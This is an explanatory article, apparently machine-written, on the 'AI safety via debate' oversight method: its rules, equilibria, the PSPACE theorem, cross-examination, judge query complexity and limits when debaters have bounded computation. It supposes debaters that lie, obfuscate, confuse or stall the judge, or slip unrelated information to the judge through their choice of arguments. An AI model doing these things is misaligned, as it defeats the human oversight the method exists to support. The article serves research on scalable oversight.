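# AI safety via debate: what its equilibrium results prove, and what changes when debaters have limited computation

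## The debate game and the argument for honest equilibria

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about the answer in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them. The judge picks a winner, and the winner receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that the best way to win would be to tell the truth, so that a person could reward correct answers without being able to work them out.

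Most methods for making AI systems behave as people want depend on a person's judgment during training. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what that person must be able to do. A person can perform some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system learns these by imitation. For other tasks, the person lacks the skill but can recognise a good performance. Few people could control the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. In the hardest tasks, the person cannot even recognise a good performance, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

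A system trained on an unreliable verdict learns to satisfy that verdict, even when it is wrong. Geoffrey Irving, the 2018 paper's lead author, gave an example from the board game Go in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A Go program that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength picks up habits that work against that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. Irving worries that human judgement will become the weak opponent once AI systems pass human ability. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than that system.

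One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first system's answer. But the person may be unable to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, and the allegation may itself be flawed. Debate extends this idea by having the two systems keep answering each other until they reach something the person can decide.

### The rules of the 2018 game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five rules:

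1. Alice and Bob both receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. Unlike in a school debating contest, where someone has to argue the assigned side, both debaters choose their own answers, so the rules don't force either one to defend a falsehood.

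The paper's running example is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since the judge could have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska one statement later.

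The debate leaves out many relevant points, such as Bali's beaches and the weather in Alaska in February. Debaters also may not change their answers. If Alice had responded to Bob's opening answer by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every relevant point, every reply to it, every reply to those replies, and so on, which no person could read. A single debate follows one path through that tree, and the path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters picked their strongest available statement at every step. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell which of two opening moves is better, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players who began from one of them.

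*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to present uses of AI. One debater writes a large change to some software and the other reviews it. The reviewer alleges that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step that calls an outside library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human judge can look up the version number without having to understand the software as a whole.

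Both debaters learn by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can use self-play, in which one neural network takes both sides, so the debaters are equally strong. Human judging is slow and expensive, so a separate model can learn to predict the judge's decisions and replace the human in most debates.

Once training is over, the developer can stop at step 2, so the system answers a user's question without a debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that the first debater can defend any position, so with enough training it will open with the one most likely to win. If honest and helpful answers win most often, the system will give those answers to users. The approach therefore depends on which strategies win, and game theory provides the terms for describing them.

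### Strategies and equilibria

A *strategy* is a rule for what a debater does in every possible situation. For example, a strategy might begin "Answer Alaska, and if the opponent answers Bali, bring up the passport." In the formal version that Holland and colleagues use, a strategy takes the question and all the messages the debater has sent or received so far, and returns a probability for each possible next message.

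A game is *zero-sum* when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as in chess if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the judge's decision be any number $V$ between −1 and 1, with Alice receiving $V$ and Bob $-V$. The debaters' interests are opposed on purpose. Irving and colleagues considered giving both debaters a bonus whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to base the bonus on, and because two debaters with a shared interest could agree on consistent lies.

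The *value* of a zero-sum game is the payoff that the first player can secure against any opponent, and also the payoff to which the second player can hold the first. With $u(A,B)$ for Alice's expected payoff when the strategies are $A$ and $B$,

$$v = \max_A \min_B u(A,B) = \min_B \max_A u(A,B).$$

The two sides are equal in every finite zero-sum game if players may randomise. Noughts and crosses has value 0, since either player can force a draw.

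A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each picks among the three moves at random with equal probability. For a game like chess, where players alternate and see everything, the idea of optimal play is enough: each side uses the best strategy against the best opponent. Irving and colleagues prefer to use Nash equilibria for debate, partly because some versions have both debaters move at once, and partly because a debater with limited capacity may be unable to work out everything that follows from what it sees. The game then behaves as if some of the information were hidden.

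In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as possible. The leader picks the strategy that does best given that response. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who has to announce a single move loses every time. The definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows a small tolerance $\alpha$. Whatever the leader commits to, the follower's payoff must be within $\alpha$ of the best it could get, and the leader's payoff must be within $\alpha$ of the best it could get against such replies.

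What it means for honesty to win depends on the order in which the debaters commit to their strategies. On the strongest reading, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. On a weaker, Stackelberg reading, every dishonest Alice loses to some Bob, but which Bob beats her may depend on her strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contrasts its own protocol, which gives the dominant-strategy guarantee, with an earlier one that gives only the Stackelberg guarantee against dishonest opponents.

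Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol, meaning the rules together with the rewards, as successful if Alice correctly answers almost all questions from the training distribution in *every* equilibrium of the resulting game. One honest equilibrium among several would not be enough, because training might settle on another.

### Limited computation

The remaining terms come from computational complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources an algorithm needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues needed these terms to say how much weaker a judge could be than the debaters.

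| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | A number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length | Long multiplication: twice as many digits means about four times the work |
| P | Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can this school schedule its exams in ten sessions without a clash? A finished timetable proves "yes" |
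| PSPACE | Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in Go with a limit on turns? |
| Oracle | A black box that answers any single query in one step | A person who answers "Does this page describe the installed version?" |

Each class contains the one before it, and most theorists expect each to be strictly larger. Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks a person can perform and NP to tasks a person can only check.

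The formal papers model the human as an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ for an algorithm $M$ that may consult an oracle $\mathcal{O}$. $M$ stands for a plan or set of instructions in ordinary language, and each query to $\mathcal{O}$ stands for asking a person one small question. A good protocol needs few queries, since each one takes a person's time. In the version Holland and colleagues describe, the oracle is random, so the same question asked twice may get different answers, as it may from people.

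An *unbounded* debater can compute anything, while a *bounded* debater has a stated limit on its computation, such as polynomial time.

### From the central claim to four premises

Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The intuition is that a lie has to be consistent with the facts around it. They tested this informally in a game where two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and Bob has to claim it shows a dog. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green patch, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. According to OpenAI's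 announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the honest player tended to win, and the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

*AI safety via debate* treats the claim as an empirical question for each setting, and a few informal games about cats and dogs do not establish it. The claim could fail because, as *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out, some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, an argument with many parts gives an opponent more to attack. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) propose measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Even in their very simple model, debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall.

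If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues also hope that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each searching for details and counterarguments that the other missed. They hope that self-play with gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network in many small steps, can find approximate equilibria and remain stable around them. Finally, they hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as systems built without safety measures. The last hope matters because developers can choose a cheaper method, and OpenAI acknowledged that systems trained to debate use more computation than systems trained to answer directly.

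These hopes bundle together several things that could be true or false separately. To get from the rules of the game to a trained system that answers correctly, an advocate of debate needs four premises:

1. Optimal play gives the correct answer.
2. The honest strategy is within the debaters' means.
3. Training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium.
4. The judge is right about the small question on which the debate ends.

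The first is about the best strategies that exist, whether or not any machine could carry them out. The second is there because real debaters have limited computation. An honest debater may know that the other side's argument is wrong but lack the computation to find the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The third concerns the learning process. Irving and the other founders of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit that began work in 2026, write in their launch announcement that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. The fourth concerns the judge, who sees only the end of a long chain of disputes, where a mistake decides the whole debate. If the person in the software example misreads the version number, the wrong debater receives the reward.

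*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar argument differently. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and this one makes four claims. One is premise 3, that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. Another is that a system at such an equilibrium makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, which covers the other three premises. The paper's key assumptions include the absence of obfuscated arguments and the quality of human input. The last two claims are that continued training keeps the error rate from drifting upward during deployment, and that the deployment setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

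The four premises guarantee only that the answers are correct. Holland and colleagues observe that a debater usually has many winning arguments and can choose among them to pass the judge information unrelated to the question, even when the verdict is correct.

The best-known theoretical result about debate, that optimal play before a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in PSPACE, supports premise 1.

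## Why optimal play in debate can decide PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove their result for a simplified game in which a computer program $H$ replaces the human judge. $H$ reads the question $q$ and what the debaters have written, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". $H$ must run in polynomial time, but the debaters have unlimited computation. Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The difficulty of the questions $H$ can answer correctly depends on how many turns the debaters have.

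### From a judge alone to a long debate

With no debaters, the judge computes $H(q)$ and can decide only questions in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a large enough model can copy any rule a person follows but has no examples to learn from on questions the person cannot answer.

Suppose Alice gets one turn to write down a string $x$, such as a finished exam timetable, for the judge to check. With this one advocate, the judge can decide problems in NP instead of only those in P. The matching training method is reinforcement learning with a single system.

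Some proposals are too hard to check even when they are written out in full. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether some circuit with at most 100 gates gives the same output as an existing chip on every input. Alice can name a small circuit, but if the chip has 64 input wires, the judge would have to compare the two on $2^{64}$ inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A turn for Bob removes the difficulty. He names one input on which he says the circuits differ, and the judge runs both of them on it. If Alice's circuit really is equivalent, no input will help Bob. If no equivalent circuit is that small, some input will expose whatever she names. The answer is "yes" exactly when

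$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which reads "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, the judge says yes". When this statement is false, every $x$ has some reply $y$ that makes the judge say no, so Bob has a winning strategy. One debater can therefore always force a win, and it is the one with the correct answer.

More turns add more alternations of "there is" and "for every":

| Turns | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
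|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)=1$ | P |
| Alice | $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$ | NP |
| Alice, Bob | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1})=1$ | $\Sigma_n$P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of $q$ | The same, with polynomially many alternations | PSPACE |

The classes with a fixed number of turns make up the polynomial hierarchy. The theorem in Irving and colleagues concerns the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

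The paper's two-sentence proof relies on a textbook theorem that every question in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of the kind in the last row. A debate with $H$ as its judge evaluates that formula. We can see why by working backwards from the end of the debate. $H$ judges each complete transcript to be a win for Alice or for Bob. A position where Alice moves is winning for her if at least one of her possible statements leads to a position that is winning for her, which is what $\exists$ means. A position where Bob moves is winning for Alice only if all of his possible statements lead to positions that are winning for her, which is what $\forall$ means. The formula is true exactly when the opening position is winning for Alice.

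The result relies mainly on the textbook theorem. Answering a PSPACE question may take an exponentially long computation, but a short debate can decide it under optimal play by repeatedly halving the part of the computation in dispute.

### Counting primes by halving

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but does not count the primes. The judge asks Alice how many of her seven lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

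| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14 and 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and gives the win to Bob.

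Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes in the lower half, and ended up claiming that 4 or 6 is prime. But she can't avoid an error, because the judge checks that her two figures add up to the total she is defending, and two correct figures cannot add up to a wrong total. Bob can therefore always choose a half with a wrong count. If she overstates one half and understates the other, he can choose either.

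If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count for every half. Bob would have had to dispute a true claim each time, and the debate would have ended with a true claim about one number. The correct answer is therefore her best opening move, because Bob has no winning reply to it.

Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and each doubling of the range adds one more. For the primes below $2^{100}$, a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers, the debate takes 100 halvings and ends with one primality test. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of $2^{50}$ steps, or about a million billion. The judge doesn't have to do this computation, but the debaters still have to know the counts.

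### Long computations

The same method settles disputes about what a computer program will do. Suppose a program starts with 1 and at each step multiplies its value by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 17. After eight steps the value is 16, but Alice claims it is 12. The judge asks her for the value halfway. She gives 13 for step four, which is correct, so Bob disputes the second half, from 13 at step four to 12 at step eight.

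Alice gives 7 for step six. The true value is 15, but two more steps do take 7 to 12, so the last part of her account is correct. The error lies between steps four and six, and Bob disputes that part. Alice then correctly gives 5 for step five. Her remaining claim is that one step takes 5 to 7. The judge multiplies 5 by 3 and gets 15 instead of 7, so Alice loses.

A dispute over $N$ steps takes about $\log_2 N$ halvings, so a dispute over a trillion steps takes about 40. The program must be deterministic, meaning that each state leads to exactly one next state, and each state must be short enough for Alice to write down.

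These conditions fit every question in PSPACE, since by definition some program answers it with a polynomial amount of memory. If the program's state takes $S$ bits to describe, there are only $2^S$ possible states. A deterministic program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so a program that finishes must do so within $2^S$ steps. Alice claims that it finishes with the answer "yes", and the two debaters halve the computation $S$ times until one step remains. With 1,000 bits of state, the computation may last $2^{1000}$ steps, but the debate needs only about 1,000 halvings. Alice provides about 1,000 bits at each halving, so the whole transcript is about a million bits long.

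State $a$ leads to state $b$ in $k$ steps if there is a middle state $m$ such that, for each half ($a$ to $m$ and $m$ to $b$), the first state leads to the last in $k/2$ steps. Alice's choice of $m$ corresponds to "there is", and Bob's choice of a half corresponds to "for each". Repeating this $S$ times produces the alternating formula that the theorem needs.

PSPACE also includes simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps, if its state is small enough to write down. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters can play a game of Go to settle which side can force a win. They call the whole result an analogy, and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge need not limit what trained systems can do. The limit could instead be the models' capacity and developers' ability to train them.

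### Why debate goes no further

A debate with a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of turns cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, whatever the rules, because a program with polynomial memory can work out who wins under optimal play by trying every possible debate one at a time.

The program writes down one complete transcript, runs the judge on it, and records the result. It then repeats this for every other possible last statement. The results determine which debater wins from the position just before that statement, so the program can reuse the space those transcripts took. It needs to store only the current transcript, one or two notes for each turn, and the judge's working memory. For a transcript of 1,000 bits, this may take $2^{1000}$ runs of the judge, but PSPACE puts no limit on time.

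Together, the two directions show that debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. Such an exact result is unusual among proposals for training AI on questions that people cannot check. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post that ranks such proposals by the questions they can settle, places imitation learning at P and debate at PSPACE. The earlier version of that ranking, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, proves only lower bounds, so a proposal might also settle questions outside its listed class. The argument about memory rules this out for debate in its basic form.

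### Older theorems about one prover and two

Both directions are much older than AI safety via debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described an imaginary computer that can split into several copies at any step. At an existential step, it accepts if at least one copy does, and at a universal step only if all of them do. They proved that this computer can decide in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can decide with polynomial memory. The imaginary computer can simulate the ordinary one by guessing a middle state of its computation and checking both halves, while the ordinary computer can simulate the imaginary one by walking through the tree of possibilities and storing only the current path.

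The machine's existential and universal steps correspond to the moves of two players. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) describes the same theorem as a game in which two players with unlimited computation argue before a polynomial-time referee. The mathematics therefore already existed by 2018, and the new idea was to train AI systems on such a game with a person as the referee.

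A theorem about *interactive proofs* seems to make the second debater unnecessary. In an interactive proof, one prover with unlimited computation tries to convince a polynomial-time judge, who may toss coins and ask unpredictable questions. An honest prover must convince the judge of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince the judge of a false claim with probability greater than 1/3. IP is the class of questions that such proofs can settle. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE, so a judge who can toss coins needs only one prover to settle every question that a judge with two debaters can.

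However, the proof needs access to the judge's code. It turns the logic of the question into algebra by using 1 for true and 0 for false, so "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "not $a$" becomes $1-a$. The result is a polynomial, which also has a value at $a=5$ or $a=12$, where the original logic has no meaning. The judge uses these extra values to catch lies. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points, so testing a false polynomial from the prover at a random point among thousands will almost certainly expose it.

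Nobody has such a formula for human judgement. A developer can ask a person whether a particular letter is acceptable, but cannot ask for the person's verdict at $a=5$. The person is an oracle, or black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false in general once a computation may consult a black box. Under the PCP theorem, a judge can check a suitably encoded proof of any NP statement by reading three randomly chosen bits.

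A judge who hears from only one prover may be unable to detect a false claim. Suppose a program can generate $2^{100}$ different letters, and the prover claims that a certain reviewer would approve all of them. The reviewer's verdicts might follow no pattern, so nothing the prover says about some letters can show that the others are acceptable. If exactly one letter is bad, a lying prover will not point it out, and a judge who puts a million random letters to the reviewer has less than a one in $10^{24}$ chance of finding it.

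Debate replaces the algebra with an opponent, Bob, who has a reason to find the error. If Alice claims that every letter is acceptable and one is not, Bob names the bad letter, the judge asks the reviewer about that letter alone, and Alice loses. If every letter is acceptable, Bob has no bad letter to name. The halving argument also works here because it never uses the inner workings of a step. If the last disputed step is "the reviewer approves this letter", the judge can ask the reviewer.

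Some theorems about two competing provers lack this advantage. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian (1997) studied games in which the players communicate with the judge in private, so neither sees everything the other says. Feigenbaum reports that one round of such a game is enough to decide any question in PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds are enough for EXP, the class of questions an algorithm can answer in exponential time. But according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the construction for EXP depends on the same algebra as the proof of IP = PSPACE, so it does not work for a judge who relies on a black box.

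### Cross-examination

Halving stops working when a single state of the computation is too large to write down. If the memory holds $2^{100}$ bits, Alice cannot state the middle of the computation in full. She can only describe part of it, and she can later interpret that description in whichever way suits the half Bob has chosen.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the remedy, *cross-examination*, to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who introduced it in 2020. A debater or the judge can question a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the later debate. The copies cannot communicate with each other. This is easy to arrange with language models, because a developer can run the same model again without the later debate in its input.

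Cross-examination extends debate to NEXP. A question belongs to NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long. One example is whether a given set of tiles with coloured edges can cover a square board with $2^{50}$ squares on each side so that touching edges always match. A proof of "yes" would list about $10^{30}$ tiles, far more than Alice could write in a debate.

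The debate goes like this:

1. Alice claims that a matching arrangement exists.
2. Bob names two neighbouring squares where he says her arrangement fails.
3. The judge asks one copy of Alice which tile lies on one of the squares, and another copy which tile lies on its neighbour.
4. Alice wins if the edges match, and Bob wins if they don't.

If a matching arrangement exists, all of Alice's copies can answer from it, and Bob cannot name a pair that mismatches. If none exists, every arrangement contains a mismatch. Each copy knows only the square it is asked about, so the copies' answers for all the squares form one fixed arrangement. Bob, who can compute anything, works out that arrangement in advance and names a pair where it fails. A single Alice answering both questions could pick the second tile to match the first and pass the test even when no matching arrangement exists.

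Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor found a closely related result 25 years earlier, in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995). They studied games where a player has imperfect recall, meaning that the player cannot remember everything from earlier rounds. If the player who argues for "yes" has imperfect recall and the opponent does not, the game can decide exactly the problems in NEXP. In this theory, forgetting makes a player more useful to the judge because the player cannot adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

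### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have a lot to read. The debate about a program with 1,000 bits of state produced a transcript of about a million bits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) how much of the question and the transcript a judge needs to see.

For a function $f$ that takes $n$ bits of input and gives a yes-or-no answer, the *debate query complexity*, written $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide the debate correctly. This is a worst-case measure, so the honest debater must be able to force the correct verdict on every input, against any opponent. The judge can choose each bit based on those already seen. Input bits and transcript bits both count towards the total, but the transcript may be of any length.

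Suppose a circuit computes $f$, where each gate combines two bits into one. The *size* of the circuit is its number of gates. Then, with logarithms to base 2,

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log(\text{size}) + 3.$$

In the proof, Alice argues that $f(x)=0$ and Bob that $f(x)=1$. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then objects to one gate, either because its value does not follow from its two inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice gave it the value 1. The judge reads Bob's choice of gate, which takes $\log(\text{size})$ bits, and then three more bits for the value Alice gave that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if his objection is right, and Alice wins otherwise.

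If $f(x)$ is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate, and Bob will have no error to point to. If $f(x)$ is 1, she can write 1 at the output gate, which concedes that $f(x)$ is 1, or she can write 0. If she writes 0, the value of at least one gate must not follow from its inputs, because otherwise the output would be 1. For a circuit with about a million gates, Bob's choice of gate takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

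Alice and Bob can instead walk down the circuit from the output, taking turns to pick which input of the current gate to follow. The judge then reads at most one bit more than the circuit's *depth*, the number of gates on its longest path. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with 1,000 input bits, a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 when Alice writes out all the gates.

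Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the term "cross-examination" for the method of writing everything out, although it involves no copies of the debaters. Alice must commit to every value before she learns which one Bob will choose, which stops her from adapting her answers, much as using separate copies would.

"AI safety via debate" then applies the method to the judge. In an ordinary debate about a PSPACE question, the judge runs in polynomial time, so a circuit of polynomial size can compute the judge's decision. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit as it processes the transcript, and Bob names one gate. A new judge checks only that gate. If the circuit has $m$ gates, the new judge reads $\log m+3$ bits. This is $O(\log n)$ because $m$ is at most polynomial in $n$.

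The reverse also holds, so the functions with a debate query complexity of $O(\log n)$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly:

$$\text{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm a polynomially long advice string, which may depend on the input's length but not on the particular input. Circuits introduce this dependence on length because there can be a different circuit for each input length.

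We can prove the reverse direction by counting the positions a judge could read. The first position is fixed, the second is one of two depending on the first bit, the third is one of four, and so on, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ positions. This number is polynomial when $\ell$ is $O(\log n)$. The debaters can skip every round that no judge would read and work out for themselves what they would have written there, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list the judge's next position after each sequence of bits, and the final verdict. With this table as the advice, the game is an ordinary debate.

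The same count shows that no judge can do much better. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must be able to query any of them, which requires more than $\log n$ queries. A judge who tosses coins and may err a third of the time still needs at least $\log n-3$ queries.

This seems to conflict with an older result. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge who tosses coins can decide any problem in PSPACE while reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input is. They compared the judge to a busy voter who can tell who won an election debate from a few random seconds of it. But their judge knows the whole input from the start, and the limit applies only to bits read from the debate. Their proof also has the players write in an error-correcting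 code and relies on the methods behind the PCP theorem, which require the judge's workings to be visible.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs "only around 20 queries", however hard the problem is. That figure is closer to the minimum than to what their construction guarantees. If the original judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates, Bob needs 60 bits to name one of them, and the new judge reads 63 bits. The constant inside $O(\log n)$ depends on the problem, but 63 bits is still a tiny fraction of the input.

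If a function in NP were found to have debate query complexity of at least $\log n+6$, the inequality above would imply that every circuit for it needs at least $8n$ gates. According to the paper, the best lower bound known for an explicit function is about $5n$. Showing that a judge needs even a few bits more than $\log n$ would therefore be a breakthrough in complexity theory, where such lower bounds have been very hard to prove.

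These reductions are all in the judge's work. The debaters still have unlimited computation, and the new protocol makes them write more, since Alice has to supply the value of every gate in the judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether reading logarithmically many bits is still enough when debaters have limited computation, and how the count changes when some of the queries go to a person. In the debate about primes below $2^{100}$, the judge could decide after reading a few dozen bits, but Bob would still have to know how many primes there are in each half of the range.

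## What the theorem assumes about the debaters and the judge

The proof that debate can settle every question in PSPACE counts a position as winning for Alice if she can make a statement that leads to another winning position. It then assumes that she makes that statement. With unlimited computation, she can find it by searching the whole tree of debates. A trained model has to find it with limited computation, and the proof gives no method other than exhaustive search.

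### The cost of honest play

Consider a program whose state is 100 bits long and which runs for $2^{100}$ steps. Alice claims to know the final state. The judge only has to read one 100-bit state at each of 100 halvings and then check a single step. But Alice must begin by giving the exact state at step $2^{99}$. Unless the program has a shortcut, she can find that state only by running the program that far, which would take about 20,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

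Some programs have shortcuts. In the earlier example of repeated multiplication by 3, Alice can get from the value at step $n$ to the value at step $2n$ by squaring it and taking the remainder after division by 17. Even with a 30-digit number in place of 17, she could reach step $2^{99}$ with 99 squarings. Nobody knows a shortcut like this that works for programs in general.

Bob faces a similar problem when Alice lies. Suppose the program can also run backwards, and an Alice with unlimited computation claims a false final state. As the midpoint, she can give either the true state, which makes only the second half of her account false, or the state she reaches by running the program backwards from her false ending, which makes only the first half false. If she picks at random, Bob sees 100 meaningless bits either way and would have to run the program for $2^{99}$ steps to tell which half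 to dispute. If he can run only a trillion steps, he has to guess in about 60 of the halvings. One wrong guess leaves him disputing a true claim, which Alice can defend to the end. His chance of guessing right every time is about one in a billion billion.

A polynomial-time method for playing every debate of this kind perfectly is unlikely to exist, because it would make P equal PSPACE. Anyone could use it to answer a PSPACE question in polynomial time, by having it play both sides and then running the judge on the transcript. Perfect play in these debates is therefore *PSPACE-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every question in PSPACE.

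The theorem does not show that polynomial-time debaters can help a judge answer questions outside P. If P = PSPACE, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE without debaters. If P ≠ PSPACE, polynomial-time debaters cannot play perfectly on some questions, and the theorem assumes perfect play.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE. *P vs. PSPACE*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, points out that it would follow from P ≠ NP. But P versus NP was also still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt a proof was "not far". Nobody knows whether polynomial-time methods exist for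 counting problems like the one about primes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Even a proof would show only that perfect play takes more than polynomial time, which could be far less than $2^{99}$ steps. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain NP problems require exponential time. He still puts the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%.

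### Three models of the debaters' computation

Formal work on debate uses three different assumptions about what the debaters can compute.

| Model | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | What a guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unbounded | Unlimited | Unlimited | Every question in PSPACE, at any cost to the debaters |
| Efficient honest side | Polynomial time | Unlimited | Questions where the honest debater's work fits its limit, against any opponent |
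| Relative bounds | A stated amount | An amount tied to the honest debater's | Questions where the honest debater's work fits its limit, against opponents within theirs |

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unbounded computation. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, the honest debater is computationally efficient. Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, bounds the debaters' computation relative to each other.

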